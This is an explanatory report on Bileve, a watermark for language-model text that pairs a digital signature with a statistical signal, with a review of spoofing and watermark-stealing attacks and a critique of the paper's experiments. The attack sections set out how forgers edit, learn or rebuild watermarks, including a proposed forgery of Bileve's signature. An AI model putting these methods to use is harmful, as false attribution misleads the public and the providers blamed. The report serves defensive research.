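# Bileve: a text watermark with a built-in digital signature to expose forged attribution to a language model

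## Text watermarks, digital signatures and how attribution is forged

Bileve is a watermarking scheme for text from large language models, designed to show when somebody has forged a text in a model's name or altered a genuine one. Zhou, Xu and two colleagues, from Northeastern University, UC Berkeley and UC Riverside, introduced it in *Bileve* (2024), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

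A text watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that a detector can later recognise. Most designers of watermarks have focused on dishonest users, such as a student who edits machine-written work to escape detection before handing it in. In forgery, which the literature calls spoofing, somebody produces a text that the detector attributes to a model, although the model did not write it or did not write it in that form. The developer then takes the blame for an insult or a false claim in the text.

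### The basic tools

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of typically 50,000 or more. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Where several tokens would fit about equally well, a watermark can influence the choice without a reader noticing. Where only one makes sense, the watermark has no alternatives to choose from. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Obama" following "Barack". Researchers call such passages low in entropy, and every scheme described here has difficulty with them.

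A hash function turns an input of any length into a fixed-length string of bits. The same input always gives the same string, but a small change to the input gives a string that looks unrelated to the original one. Watermarks use hashes to make choices that look random but that a detector can repeat. Signature schemes use them to reduce a long message to a short digest.

A digital signature uses a secret key and a public key. The owner computes the signature, a string of bits, from the message and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, but cannot use that key to sign a new message, even after seeing many valid signatures. If one character of the message changes, the check fails.

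This report uses p-values and perplexity throughout. A p-value is the probability that text without the watermark would score at least as well on the detector's test as the text in question, so a small p-value is evidence that the watermark is present. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model (formally, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token). Lower perplexity usually goes with more fluent text, but a known flaw of the measure is that repetitive text also scores low.

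### The green list

The scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues is the reference point for most later work. Before each new token, the program hashes the previous token, along with a secret key if the provider wants to keep the rule private, and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list of the rest. The program adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and samples the next token. Green tokens therefore appear more often than they would by chance, except where one token already has a probability near 1 and adding δ makes no difference.

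The detector does not need the model. It rebuilds the green list at every position from the previous token and counts the green tokens. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what ordinary text would give. A threshold of z = 4 corresponds to about three false alarms in 100,000 texts. In one test with 200-token outputs, the detector recognised 98.4% of watermarked texts at that threshold.

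Suppose a text has 300 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector finds 200 green tokens. Ordinary text would have about 150, with a standard deviation of 8.7, so the z-score is about 5.8 and the p-value is around four in a billion. If somebody then edits the text and ten green tokens turn red, the count falls to 190 and the z-score to about 4.6, still well above a detection threshold of 4. Inserting a "not" in the right place or changing a name can reverse the text's meaning while altering fewer tokens than that, and the detector will still attribute the text to the model.

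An editor who knows the key can remove ten green tokens with fewer than ten edits. Each token determines the green list for the next one, so one replacement can turn two tokens red, and five well-chosen replacements might be enough. An editor without the key can't tell which replacements will be red, and many will be green again. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a harsher case, in which an attacker who knows the rule changes 200 tokens in an all-green text of 1,000 and turns 400 red, but the z-score is still 6.3.

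Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) simplified the scheme in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. Their version, Unigram, uses one fixed green list for every position, so an edit affects only the token it touches. They proved that Unigram is twice as robust to edits as the original, but acknowledged that an attacker who collects enough output can more easily guess a fixed list. Xuandong Zhao, the first author, later co-wrote the Bileve paper, which uses Unigram as its robust baseline.

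### A stored random sequence, and a signature inside the text

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) replaces the hashing of earlier tokens with a long key sequence of random numbers, which the provider stores. In the stronger of the paper's two versions, each position in the sequence holds a number r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's own probability for that token, so it favours tokens with both a high probability and a high number. Averaged over all possible key sequences, each token is picked exactly as often as the model would have drawn it, which is what "distortion-free" means. The detector searches for the stretch of the sequence that fits the text best. It adds up log(1 − r) over the tokens, and this alignment cost becomes strongly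 negative when the text follows the sequence. An allowance for insertions and deletions lets the detector find the match even after editing. For a p-value, the detector repeats the calculation with fresh random sequences and counts how often one of them fits at least as well as the real one, so a hundred repeats cannot give a p-value below 1/101. On two models without instruction training, 35 tokens were enough for detection at p ≤ 0.01 even after random edits had corrupted 40–50% of them. Answers to ordinary user instructions were much harder to detect because they have less entropy. Only about a quarter of those were detectable at the same level, at a median length of around 100 tokens.

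The signature half of Bileve derives from a scheme that first circulated in 2023. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe its later form in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. The model writes an opening passage freely. The program hashes that passage, signs the digest with the provider's secret key, and writes the signature bit by bit into the text that follows. For each block of text, it lets the model propose continuations until one hashes to the required value. Anyone with the public key can recover the opening passage and the bits and check that they match. Nobody can make a new text pass without copying from a genuine one a stretch at least as long as the signed message. An error-correcting code handles places where the model has no real choice, such as the word after "Tyrannosaurus". Zhou and colleagues describe the code as a way to survive edits and warn that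 it would help forgers, but the 2025 paper uses it only for these low-entropy places. The scheme has two large drawbacks. One signature takes up roughly 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and a few edits in the wrong places destroy it, unless the text is long enough to hold another complete copy. The scheme writes its bits into characters, not tokens, because splitting the text into tokens again may not reproduce the original split.

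### Three weaknesses that forgers use

Zhou and colleagues classify spoofing attacks by the weakness each one exploits and order them from those that require the most access to those that require the least.

The most demanding kind of forgery requires the key. In the green-list schemes and the stored-sequence scheme, the detector uses the same secret as the generator, so a platform or court expert who receives the key to check texts could also watermark their own texts. If the provider keeps the key to itself, everyone else has to trust what the provider says. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of a company in court over an inappropriate text, where the accused would be the only party able to test it. A public query service partly solves this problem, but an attacker can use the detector's answers to steer a forgery. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this attack in *No Free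 Lunch in LLM Watermarking* and proposed adding random noise to the detector's score. In *No free lunch in LLM watermarking*, a plain-language account of the same work, Pang (2024) reports that the noise cut the success of such forgeries to 0% on the Kirchenbauer scheme, while detection accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%.

An attacker without the key can try to learn the watermark pattern from samples. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a second model on watermarked output from a safety-trained chat model that had refused every harmful request in the test. The second model answered 71% of those requests, and its harmful answers carried the chat model's watermark with a median p-value of 0.002. A detector that accepts any p-value below 0.01 would have attributed the typical forgery to the chat model, while one using the stricter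 z = 4 threshold would not. Gu and colleagues concluded that people should use watermarks only to detect machine-written text in general, not to assign blame to a particular model.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, made forgery cheaper and more effective. They estimated the green lists statistically from a model's answers, for less than $50 in query costs at early-2024 prices, and then produced texts that passed as that model's more than 80% of the time. Their main target was a refined variant of the Kirchenbauer scheme that earlier work had considered safe. The same estimate also helped them remove watermarks, which weakens the idea that a scheme can gain resistance to one attack by accepting less resistance to the other.

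One defence against learned forgeries is to switch among several keys. Pang reports that using three keys reduced the success rate of pattern stealing from 91% to 13%. With more than seven keys it fell almost to zero, but an attacker could then remove the watermark more than 97% of the time by asking the same question repeatedly and averaging out the keys. Another defence is to test text for signs of forgery. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, a 2025 paper from ETH Zurich, found that learned forgeries contain statistical artifacts that genuine watermarked text lacks, and that tests for these artifacts worked well against all the learning-based methods it examined.

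Such tests address imitation, but they help less when most of the text is genuine, as in the attack Pang and colleagues call piggyback spoofing. The attacker obtains one watermarked answer, changes a few words and publishes the result as the model's own. A robust watermark remains detectable after these changes, and the more edits it tolerates, the more the attacker can alter. The team instructed GPT-4 to make each text false or reverse its meaning by changing fewer than three words, a limit it did not always keep to, and 94.17% of the results stayed above z = 4. Of 100 that the team checked by hand, 92 were fluent and had wrong or opposite content. After editing, one passage on early computers said that people had used them for 700 years and that the ENIAC was 1,000 times slower than its rivals, but its z-score fell only from 4.93 to 4.36. A cruder attack adds offensive words, which at the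 median could amount to more than 20% of the original length before the watermark was no longer detected. Zhou and colleagues devised a related attack, semantic manipulation, for their own tests.

### How well current schemes resist

Research since Bileve has concentrated on learned forgeries, and attackers now need less than they did in 2024. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model on a watermarked model's output, measures how the training shifts the small model's token scores, and adds that shift to another model's scores as it generates text. The method requires no knowledge of the watermark. *DITTO* reports that it works on sampling-based watermarks as well as green lists, and that the forged signal can be strengthened without a discernible loss of quality.

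In *RLSpoofer*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2026) set the attacker a harder task, which is to rewrite a given text so that it carries the watermark and keeps its meaning. This is closer to what someone who wanted to forge a particular false statement would need. They tested six schemes, including the Kirchenbauer scheme and Unigram. Using only 100 pairs of original and watermarked text, a model with four billion parameters succeeded 62.0% of the time against a scheme called PF-Watermark, while an older method using 10,000 examples succeeded 6% of the time. PF-Watermark is distortion-free, meaning that it leaves the model's distribution intact, but this did not protect it from the attack.

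DITTO did badly under these rules. With the smallest attacking model, it succeeded on the Kirchenbauer scheme in 1.0% of cases, against 35.8% for plain training on watermarked samples, because its rewrites mostly lost the meaning of the original. An and colleagues used larger models and did not ask them to preserve a given text, so this result does not refute theirs. It suggests that forging a watermark on arbitrary text is much easier than forging it on a chosen text. None of the six schemes embeds a public-key signature in the text, so the results are not evidence against signatures.

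### Surviving edits and revealing them

Signatures would stop both the learned forgery and the piggyback edit, but harmless edits also break them. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the schemes by Kirchenbauer, Zhao and Kuditipudi are robust but neither unforgeable nor tamper-evident, while Fairoze's is unforgeable and tamper-evident but not robust.

Adjusting the threshold does not solve this problem, because the score measures only how much of the pattern is left, not how the changes affected the meaning. The 300-token text still has a z-score of 4.6 after editing. At a threshold of 4, the model's developer is held responsible for a sentence that somebody else reversed. At a threshold of 5, the detector rejects the forgery, but it also rejects a genuine text after the same amount of ordinary copy-editing, and a cheat can escape detection with fewer changes.

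A robust watermark survives edits, but detecting tampering requires a signal that edits break. So Pang and colleagues advised against treating a robust watermark alone as proof of authenticity, and suggested adding a fragile, signature-based one. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) points out that designers of image watermarks already pair the two kinds. Bileve attempts to fit both into text, which has less room for them because they must share the same few hundred token choices.

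## How Bileve writes and checks its two signals

In Bileve, the tokens after the opening of the text carry a digital signature that certifies the opening. The watermark, which Zhou and colleagues call the coarse-grained signal, runs through the whole text. Both signals depend on which token the program picks next, so the design centers on a rule for picking tokens that serves both.

### Generating a text

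The provider keeps a secret signing key and a key sequence of random numbers, Ξ. In the published experiments, Ξ has 300 entries, one for each token of a 300-token text. Each entry contains one number for every token in the vocabulary, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens requires 15 million numbers.

For each response, the program picks a random starting point in the list Ξ and reads from there, wrapping around at the end, a method from Kuditipudi and colleagues. It then picks tokens by fixed rules. The random starting point allows up to 300 different answers to a prompt that would otherwise always get the same one.

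The model then writes the 44 message tokens. At each position, the program ranks the whole vocabulary by a score that combines the model's probabilities with that position's random numbers, and takes the top-ranked token.

Next, the program hashes the 44 tokens and signs the resulting digest, which gives a 256-bit signature. Zhou and colleagues write the signature as the secret key multiplied by the digest. With ordinary numbers, anyone could divide the signature by the digest to recover the key, so the formula presumably means multiplication on an elliptic curve, as in the BLS signatures that Fairoze and colleagues use.

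The remaining 256 tokens carry one signature bit each. A second hash function, h, is public and assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. At each position the program ranks the vocabulary and picks the highest-ranked token whose value under h equals the next signature bit. About half the tokens have each value, so the top candidate fits about half the time and the program seldom has to go far down the ranking. Even where only one continuation makes sense, the program must pick a different token about half the time.

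The program uses the secret key only once, to sign the digest. Every later step needs only h, Ξ and a language model, which limits what the signature can prove.

Each signature bit in Bileve depends on a single token, so replacing a token can change only that token's bit. This makes the signature much shorter than in Fairoze and colleagues' scheme, where each bit depends on a whole block of text and all the earlier blocks that carry the same signature, and changing one block also scrambles the bits after it. Bileve has no error-correcting code, so all 256 bits must be right. The published code differs somewhat from the paper and uses 512 signature tokens by default, according to *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*.

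### The ranking score

The score, which Zhou and colleagues call weighted rank addition, is

WRA = R(p) + γ · R(ξ).

Here p is the model's probability for a token, and ξ is the token's random number in the current entry of Ξ. R is the token's rank, starting at 0, when the program sorts the vocabulary from smallest value to largest. The weight γ is less than 1 and determines how much the random numbers count.

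Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and γ is 0.4.

| Token | Probability | R(p) | Random number | R(ξ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.15 | 3 | 0.90 | 4 | 4.6 |
| C | 0.08 | 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 2.8 |
| D | 0.05 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.4 |
| E | 0.02 | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 1.2 |

B comes first, although the model gives A a much higher probability. If this is a message token, the program outputs B. If it is a signature token with a required bit of 1, and only C, D and E hash to 1, the program skips B and A and outputs C.

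The paper is inconsistent about this second step. Its text and overview diagram rank the candidates by the score, but Algorithm 1 computes the score in line 8 and then sorts the tokens by their logits in line 9. The example would yield C either way. Over a whole text the difference is large, because sorting by logits would make the signature tokens independent of Ξ and leave the coarse signal in only the 44 message tokens.

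The score uses only the order of the probabilities, not their size. If the model gave A a probability of 0.99 and the others kept their order, the scores would not change and B would still win. Unlike Bileve's rule, the rule of Kuditipudi and colleagues is distortion-free, and it would choose A in that case.

Zhou and colleagues set γ to 0.001. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, R(ξ) can reach about 50,000, so the random term can add up to 50 points to a token's score and move it some 50 places, whatever probabilities the model assigns. A rough calculation from the formula suggests that, for a message token, the model's top-ranked candidate is chosen less than one time in five, and the chosen token ranks about fifth on average. The design therefore reduces text quality somewhat even before the signature adds its own constraints. Signature tokens come from further down the model's ranking,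 because half the candidates have the wrong bit.

### Relation to earlier watermarks

Like the Kirchenbauer scheme, Bileve aims to bias the choice of tokens in a way that a detector can find with a statistical test, without access to the model. It does not use a green list.

The hash h splits the vocabulary into two halves that resemble a green list and a red list, but the split is public and never changes. The signature bits determine which half the program must draw from at each position. Those bits look random, so a Bileve text contains about as many tokens from one half as from the other, and counting them would not reveal the watermark.

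The coarse signal descends from work by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. His method, described in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), computes random numbers from a secret key and the preceding tokens, then uses them to pick the next token. Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme picks tokens by the same rule but takes its random numbers from a stored sequence. Bileve keeps that scheme's stored sequence and statistical test but replaces the selection rule with its own ranking score.

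### Checking a text

A detector receives the public key, the hash h and the key sequence Ξ. It does not need the model or the prompt.

The detector checks the signature first. It hashes the first 44 tokens to get the digest, applies h to each of the next 256 tokens to read off the signature bits, and uses the public key to test whether the bits match the digest. The check fails if any message token changes, because that alters the digest. It also fails if a token is inserted or deleted later in the text, because that moves all the following bits out of place.

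For the coarse signal, the detector calculates the alignment cost, which in Bileve is the average of log(1 − ξ) over the tokens. At any fixed starting point, text unrelated to Ξ has an average cost of −1. This follows from the distribution that Milis and colleagues give for the sum of −log(1 − ξ) over n unrelated tokens, which has a mean of n.

The detector tries all 300 starting points in Ξ and keeps the lowest cost. This search also lowers the cost for unrelated text, which would be around −1.2 for 300 tokens.

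The cost can show which version of the ranking step the experiments used. If the program ranked candidates by the score, signature tokens should average about −2.5. If it sorted them by logits, signature tokens should score like unrelated text. Zhou and colleagues report a cost of −2.5 for the third of five segments of a text before an attack. If the segments are equal in length, the third contains only signature tokens. The program therefore seems to have ranked by the score, and line 9 of the algorithm is probably a mistake.

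To allow for insertions and deletions, the detector uses a version of the cost based on edit distance. At each step it can pair the next token with the next entry of Ξ, skip an entry, or skip a token, and each skip adds a fixed penalty. The paper uses γ for both this penalty and the weight in the ranking score, but the two are unrelated. The detector chooses the combination of steps with the lowest total cost, so an inserted word adds one penalty and the rest of the text still lines up with Ξ.

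Bileve computes its p-value as Kuditipudi and colleagues do, by comparing how well the text fits Ξ with how well it fits fresh random sequences. Zhou and colleagues use 100 random sequences and a threshold of 0.01, so a text passes only if none of them fits as well as Ξ. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that every possible p-value is equally likely for unrelated text, so such a text passes by chance about once in 101 times. According to *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering*, the published code uses only 20 random sequences by default, so its p-value cannot fall below 1/21, which is above the 0.01 threshold.

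### The five verdicts

The detector combines the results as follows.

| Verdict | Signature | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intact text from the model | Valid | The owner raises no objection, so nobody runs a statistical test |
| 2. Text from the model in which somebody replaced tokens without breaking the signature | Valid | The owner objects, and one segment fits Ξ much worse than the others |
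| 3. Genuine harmful output | Valid | The owner objects, and all segments fit Ξ normally |
| 4. Text from the model that somebody altered | Invalid | The whole text still fits Ξ, with a p-value below 0.01 |
| 5. Text from another source | Invalid | The text does not fit Ξ |

Bileve addresses piggyback spoofing with verdict 4. The distinction between verdicts 3 and 4 matters most to a provider accused of producing something offensive, because verdict 3 means the model's safety training failed, while verdict 4 means someone else may have written the words.

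Verdicts 1 to 3 all require a valid signature, and the choice among them depends partly on whether the owner objects to the text. Zhou and colleagues expect the owner to object when a text seems to break the model's safety rules. The owner would notice an offensive sentence but might miss a wrong date or a changed dosage, and the text would then receive verdict 1 if its signature was valid.

### What a valid signature proves

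Zhou and colleagues give no security theorem for Bileve, and they state in the required NeurIPS checklist that the paper contains no theoretical results. They argue instead that the scheme's cryptographic design makes it asymmetric and unlearnable, so they test it only against attacks that exploit robustness.

Two related works show what a formal guarantee would look like. Fairoze and colleagues prove that a forger must copy at least a minimum length of genuine text. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines unforgeability so that it can coexist with robustness. Under that definition, it must be infeasible for an attacker to produce a text that passes the check unless some sufficiently long part of it is close to an output the attacker has seen. The definition allows for light edits but specifies exactly how much of an accepted text must come from the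 model.

For Bileve, the standard properties of signatures support only the conclusion that the first 44 tokens came from the provider if the signature is valid. The other 256 tokens carry the signature, but it does not cover them, as *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering* also points out. They make up 85% of the text.

Zhou and colleagues recognise part of this problem, which they call a signature preservation attack. If somebody replaces a signature token with another that has the same value under h, the signature stays valid. A random replacement has the same value about half the time, so three random replacements leave the signature intact about one time in eight. Because h is public, an attacker can also test candidate words in advance and use only those that have the same value. Zhou and colleagues consider such attacks rare, since the new token must also make sense in its context.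 This limits attackers where few words fit, but a writer who wants to reverse a claim usually has several to choose from, and on average half of them will have the right value.

The defence is the local test, in which the detector splits the text into segments and looks for one that fits Ξ worse than the rest. A replacement token chosen for its meaning has a random number unrelated to the model's choice, so it contributes −1 on average, compared with about −2.5 for the original token. In a segment of 60 tokens, three replacements would raise the average cost only from −2.5 to about −2.4. Unrelated text of that length would reach about −1.4 at its best starting point, so the altered segment would still have the lowest possible p-value and would not stand out. In Zhou and colleagues' demonstration, the cost of the attacked segment rose to −1.3, which suggests that they replaced most of its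 tokens. The local test can therefore reveal a rewritten passage but is unlikely to reveal a few replacements that reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The published algorithm also seems to permit a larger forgery, which Zhou and colleagues do not discuss. An attacker could take a genuine text, read its 256 signature bits, keep the 44 message tokens and have another language model write a new continuation in which every token has the required value under h. The detector would find the same message and bits and accept the signature. The attacker needs a genuine opening that suits the forgery, but 44 tokens are only two or three sentences, and a harmless prompt could supply them. Fairoze and colleagues' theorem does not rule out this kind of forgery, because under it an attacker need only copy as much text as the signed message contains.

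### What sharing the key sequence allows

The local test would expose such a continuation if the attacker did not have Ξ. But Zhou and colleagues give Ξ to every detector so that outsiders can check texts without relying on the provider. Anyone who can test for the coarse signal can therefore also forge it, as in the earlier shared-key schemes. Zhou and colleagues' definition of an unforgeable signature requires that it be hard to learn, even for someone who has everything the detector uses. Bileve's signature arguably meets that requirement, but its coarse signal does not.

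The consequences for the verdicts are inferences from Bileve's design, and nobody has demonstrated them on Bileve. First, somebody who holds Ξ could cause a false verdict 4 by writing a text with any other model, choosing tokens that follow the sequence, and leaving out the signature. The signature check would fail but the coarse signal would be present, so the detector would report that the text came from the provider's model and was later altered, even though that model wrote none of it. An "altered" verdict is therefore good evidence that the text is not an intact output of the model, but weak evidence that the model had any part in it, unless the people who hold Ξ are trustworthy. Milis and colleagues support this reading with their finding that a fully open detector makes forgery possible for related watermarks.

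Combining Ξ with a copied opening would be worse for the provider. An attacker could find the starting point of the genuine text in Ξ and write a continuation that matches both the signature bits and the key sequence. The signature would be valid and every segment would fit normally, so the detector would return verdict 3 and attribute somebody else's harmful text to the model, which Bileve is meant to prevent.

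Verdict 4 also has a weakness that does not depend on Ξ. It does not indicate how much of a text has changed, or where. If a user publishes a harmful answer that the model gave, but deletes one word while copying it, the signature fails and the verdict moves from 3 to 4. The provider could then point to the alteration, although the model wrote the harmful sentences. Somebody would need the original text to show that those sentences had not changed.

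The provider could reduce the risk of forgery by publishing the public key and h while keeping Ξ private. Outsiders could still check signatures, but they would need the provider's help to distinguish an altered text from one the model never wrote, or to investigate a suspicious text with a valid signature. They would again have to trust the provider in disputed cases, where its interests are most at stake.

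## What the authors' experiments showed

In experiments published in 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested Bileve on two language models that were small and already dated. OPT-1.3B, from 2022, has 1.3 billion parameters, and LLaMA-7B, from 2023, has seven billion. Both are base models, which continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests.

The prompts came from two collections, OpenGen and LFQA. OpenGen has 3,000 short passages from Wikipedia, and the model has to continue the opening sentence of each. LFQA has 3,000 questions posted on Reddit in the second half of 2021, each with a human answer. Every output had 300 tokens. The ranking score used a γ of 0.001, and the p-value used 100 random sequences.

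Zhou and colleagues compared Bileve with Unigram and with a signature that has no coarse signal, which they call the single-level signature, or SLS. They did not test the original Kirchenbauer scheme, but this probably does not make Bileve look better, because Unigram is harder to beat. When Zhao and colleagues compared Unigram with the Kirchenbauer scheme on LLaMA-7B at a false-alarm rate of 1%, both detected every unedited text. After ChatGPT had paraphrased the OpenGen outputs, Unigram still detected 86.6% and the Kirchenbauer scheme 56.5%. A test of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme would have been more useful, because Bileve borrows its stored sequence and the comparison would have shown what was lost by adding the signature and the new ranking rule.

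SLS is based on the scheme by Fairoze and colleagues but puts one signature bit into each token. Their own program puts one or two bits into each block of 16 or 32 characters, which restricts the model's output much less. The results for SLS are therefore weak evidence of the original scheme's text quality.

### Detection

Zhou and colleagues report detection rates for OPT-1.3B only. For the edited texts, they deleted, added and replaced tokens at random, changing 10% of the total.

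| Texts | Scheme | Found, OpenGen | Found, LFQA | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Unigram | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Unedited | SLS | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Unedited | Bileve | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% edited | Unigram | 99.2% | 99.7% | 1% |
| 10% edited | SLS | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% edited | Bileve | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0% |

SLS could reach 100% on unedited texts only if every signature was intact. A 2026 rerun of the code in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* found that most signatures fail when the delivered text is tokenized again, so Zhou and colleagues probably checked the model's original tokens.

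SLS was bound to fail on the edited texts, because changing 10 percent of 300 tokens makes 30 edits, far more than the signature can survive. Fairoze and colleagues' full scheme would also have failed, since its error-correcting code allowed for at most two errors and the same rate of editing would change about 100 tokens in its shortest version.

The test shows that Bileve's coarse signal can identify the source after the signature has failed, which is why Zhou and colleagues added it. But the test was mild. If a tenth of the tokens lose their match with the key sequence, the average alignment cost should rise only from about −2.5 to −2.35, while unrelated text scores around −1.2. Kuditipudi and colleagues corrupted up to half the tokens in their tests. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 10%, so their results do not show how much editing would hide the source.

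They also did not test paraphrasing, which someone trying to remove a watermark would probably use. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing with ChatGPT cut Unigram's detection rate on LFQA to 44.2%. Bileve's alignment test allows for inserted and deleted words, but paraphrasing also replaces and reorders words, and its effect on Bileve could be large.

Bileve leads Unigram on edited texts by 0.6 percentage points on OpenGen and 0.2 on LFQA. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, and the differences are too small to matter in practice.

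Like Zhao and colleagues before them, Zhou and colleagues fixed Unigram's false-positive rate at 1% rather than measuring it. They also list a detection threshold of z = 6, which nominally corresponds to one false alarm in a billion, so it is unclear which of the two settings they used.

Bileve's rate of zero is harder to explain, because with 100 random sequences the coarse test alone should flag about 1% of unrelated texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that the p-value is valid whatever statistic the detector uses, so the new ranking score does not change this expected rate.

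Chance is unlikely to explain the absence of false alarms. A detection rate of 99.9% requires at least about 670 edited texts, because one miss among fewer would round to a lower figure. Zhou and colleagues' F1 scores for Unigram, which combine missed texts and false alarms, imply that they used about as many unrelated texts. The coarse test should have flagged about seven of 670 unrelated texts, and the probability of flagging none is roughly one in 800.

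Zhou and colleagues may have counted a false positive only when an unrelated text had a valid signature, which practically never happens. The zero would then apply to the signature check and the 99.9% to the coarse signal, and no single way of using the detector would achieve both. They may instead have applied a fixed cutoff to the alignment cost rather than using the p-value. Alignment costs for generated and unrelated texts are so far apart that a cutoff halfway between them would produce almost no false alarms. The zero would then be correct, but for a different test from the one they describe. The published code's default of 20 random sequences can't explain the zero, since no text at all would then pass at a threshold of 0.01.

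If a platform checked a million human-written texts with the test as described, the detector would label about 10,000 of them as altered outputs of the model. Using more random sequences would lower this number, but each additional sequence requires another alignment of the text.

The table also doesn't show how often the detector reached the right verdict. It records whether Bileve connected a text to the model, but not whether it could distinguish a genuine safety failure (verdict 3) from an alteration (verdict 4). Testing this would require harmful outputs from a safety-trained model, and neither model had safety training.

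### Text quality

Zhou and colleagues measured perplexity with a larger model, LLaMA-13B. Unigram's perplexity was close to that of human text, while Bileve and SLS both had higher perplexity. The researchers attribute this to the signature, which often forces the program to skip the best token. On OpenGen with OPT-1.3B, Bileve's perplexity was 23.08% lower than that of SLS. The schemes ranked similarly on LLaMA-7B.

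The comparison with SLS mixes the effect of the watermark with that of the sampling method. SLS used nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable tokens and sometimes picks an unlikely one. Bileve always takes the highest-ranked token that has the right bit. Picking more predictable tokens lowers perplexity with or without a watermark. If SLS had always taken the model's most probable token with the right bit, it would probably have scored better than Bileve, which adds a random term that changes the ranking.

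Zhou and colleagues argue that perplexity makes Bileve look worse than it is in comparison with Unigram, because repetitive text scores better on that measure. Their sample outputs partly support this. One of Unigram's answers is a single drawn-out "Uhhh", and its passage about volcanoes mentions the same eruption three times. Bileve's continuation of the volcano prompt is less repetitive, but it moves from the early Miocene to the Triassic and Jurassic, more than 100 million years earlier. A model as small as OPT-1.3B also makes such mistakes without a watermark, so a few samples cannot show how much Bileve lowers the quality of the text.

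Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to grade OPT-1.3B's answers to the LFQA questions, using a method from Fairoze and colleagues that scores text from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Bileve scored 16 ± 6.52 and Unigram 16 ± 9.62. Fairoze and colleagues' own test used news articles and a stronger model, Mistral 7B. Every scheme in that test averaged between 27 and 40, as did ordinary generation without a watermark.

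The tasks and models differ, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Still, 16 out of 100 is a low score, and a tie between two sets of poor answers is weak evidence that Bileve does not reduce quality. Zhou and colleagues give no score for OPT-1.3B without a watermark, so both schemes might have lowered quality by the same amount, or the model's answers might already have been so poor that GPT-4 Turbo could not detect further loss.

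They add that human evaluation found no noticeable loss of quality, but they don't say how many people took part, what they read or how they rated it. In the NeurIPS checklist, they state that the paper involves no research with human subjects, so they may have read the outputs themselves. Zhao and colleagues gave more detail about their evaluation of Unigram. They paid crowd workers to rate 100 watermarked and 100 ordinary texts from LLaMA-7B on a scale from 1 to 5, with two ratings for each text, and the averages were 3.665 and 3.660, respectively.

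Bileve would probably reduce text quality more on current models. Models trained to follow instructions usually give the most likely next token a higher probability, but Bileve's ranking score doesn't depend on how high that probability is. The coarse signal should therefore be as strong as it was on OPT-1.3B, but each departure from the most likely token would do more damage to the text.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that text quality needs to improve and suggest several remedies, but tested none. One is to skip the signature bit where the next token is predictable, and not to use Bileve for prompts that leave the model little choice. This would address the most damaging substitutions, but the detector would have to work out which tokens carry no signature bit without access to the model or the prompt, and one wrong guess would misalign every later bit.

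Another suggestion is to spread each bit over several tokens, as Fairoze and colleagues do. The program could then look for a natural phrase with the right hash value, instead of forcing the choice at every token. But with four tokens per bit, a 256-bit signature would take up 1,024 tokens, and that extra length would remove Bileve's main practical advantage over the earlier scheme.

For short outputs, they propose signature schemes with shorter signatures, which would leave more of the text unconstrained. But 256 bits is already less than the 328 that Fairoze and colleagues embedded, and a signature that is too short is easier to forge. For long outputs, they suggest embedding several signed messages, which would help more with editing than with quality.

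### Attacks

The attack that Zhou and colleagues devised, semantic manipulation, turns a harmless answer into an offensive or harmful one with as few edits as possible. They define it as an optimisation problem:

maximise R(original) − R(altered), subject to LD(original, altered) ≤ εT.

R is the score from a reward model, a program trained to predict how much people would like an answer. LD is the Levenshtein distance, here the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. T is the length of the original, and ε is the share of it that the attacker may edit. The attacker looks for the edits that lower the reward score most within that limit.

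The attacker asks a second language model to make the changes to the text within the budget. If the detector no longer finds the watermark, the attacker multiplies ε by a factor α between 0 and 1 and tries again. For a 300-word answer with ε = 0.2, the budget is 60 edits, and with α = 0.5 it falls to 30 on the second attempt. The attacker needs a genuine answer, a public language model and access to the detector, but no key or large collection of watermarked samples.

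Piggyback spoofing exploits the same weakness. The main difference is that a reward model measures the attacker's success. This measure works better for insults than for misinformation, since a small factual change could make an answer dangerous without lowering its score much.

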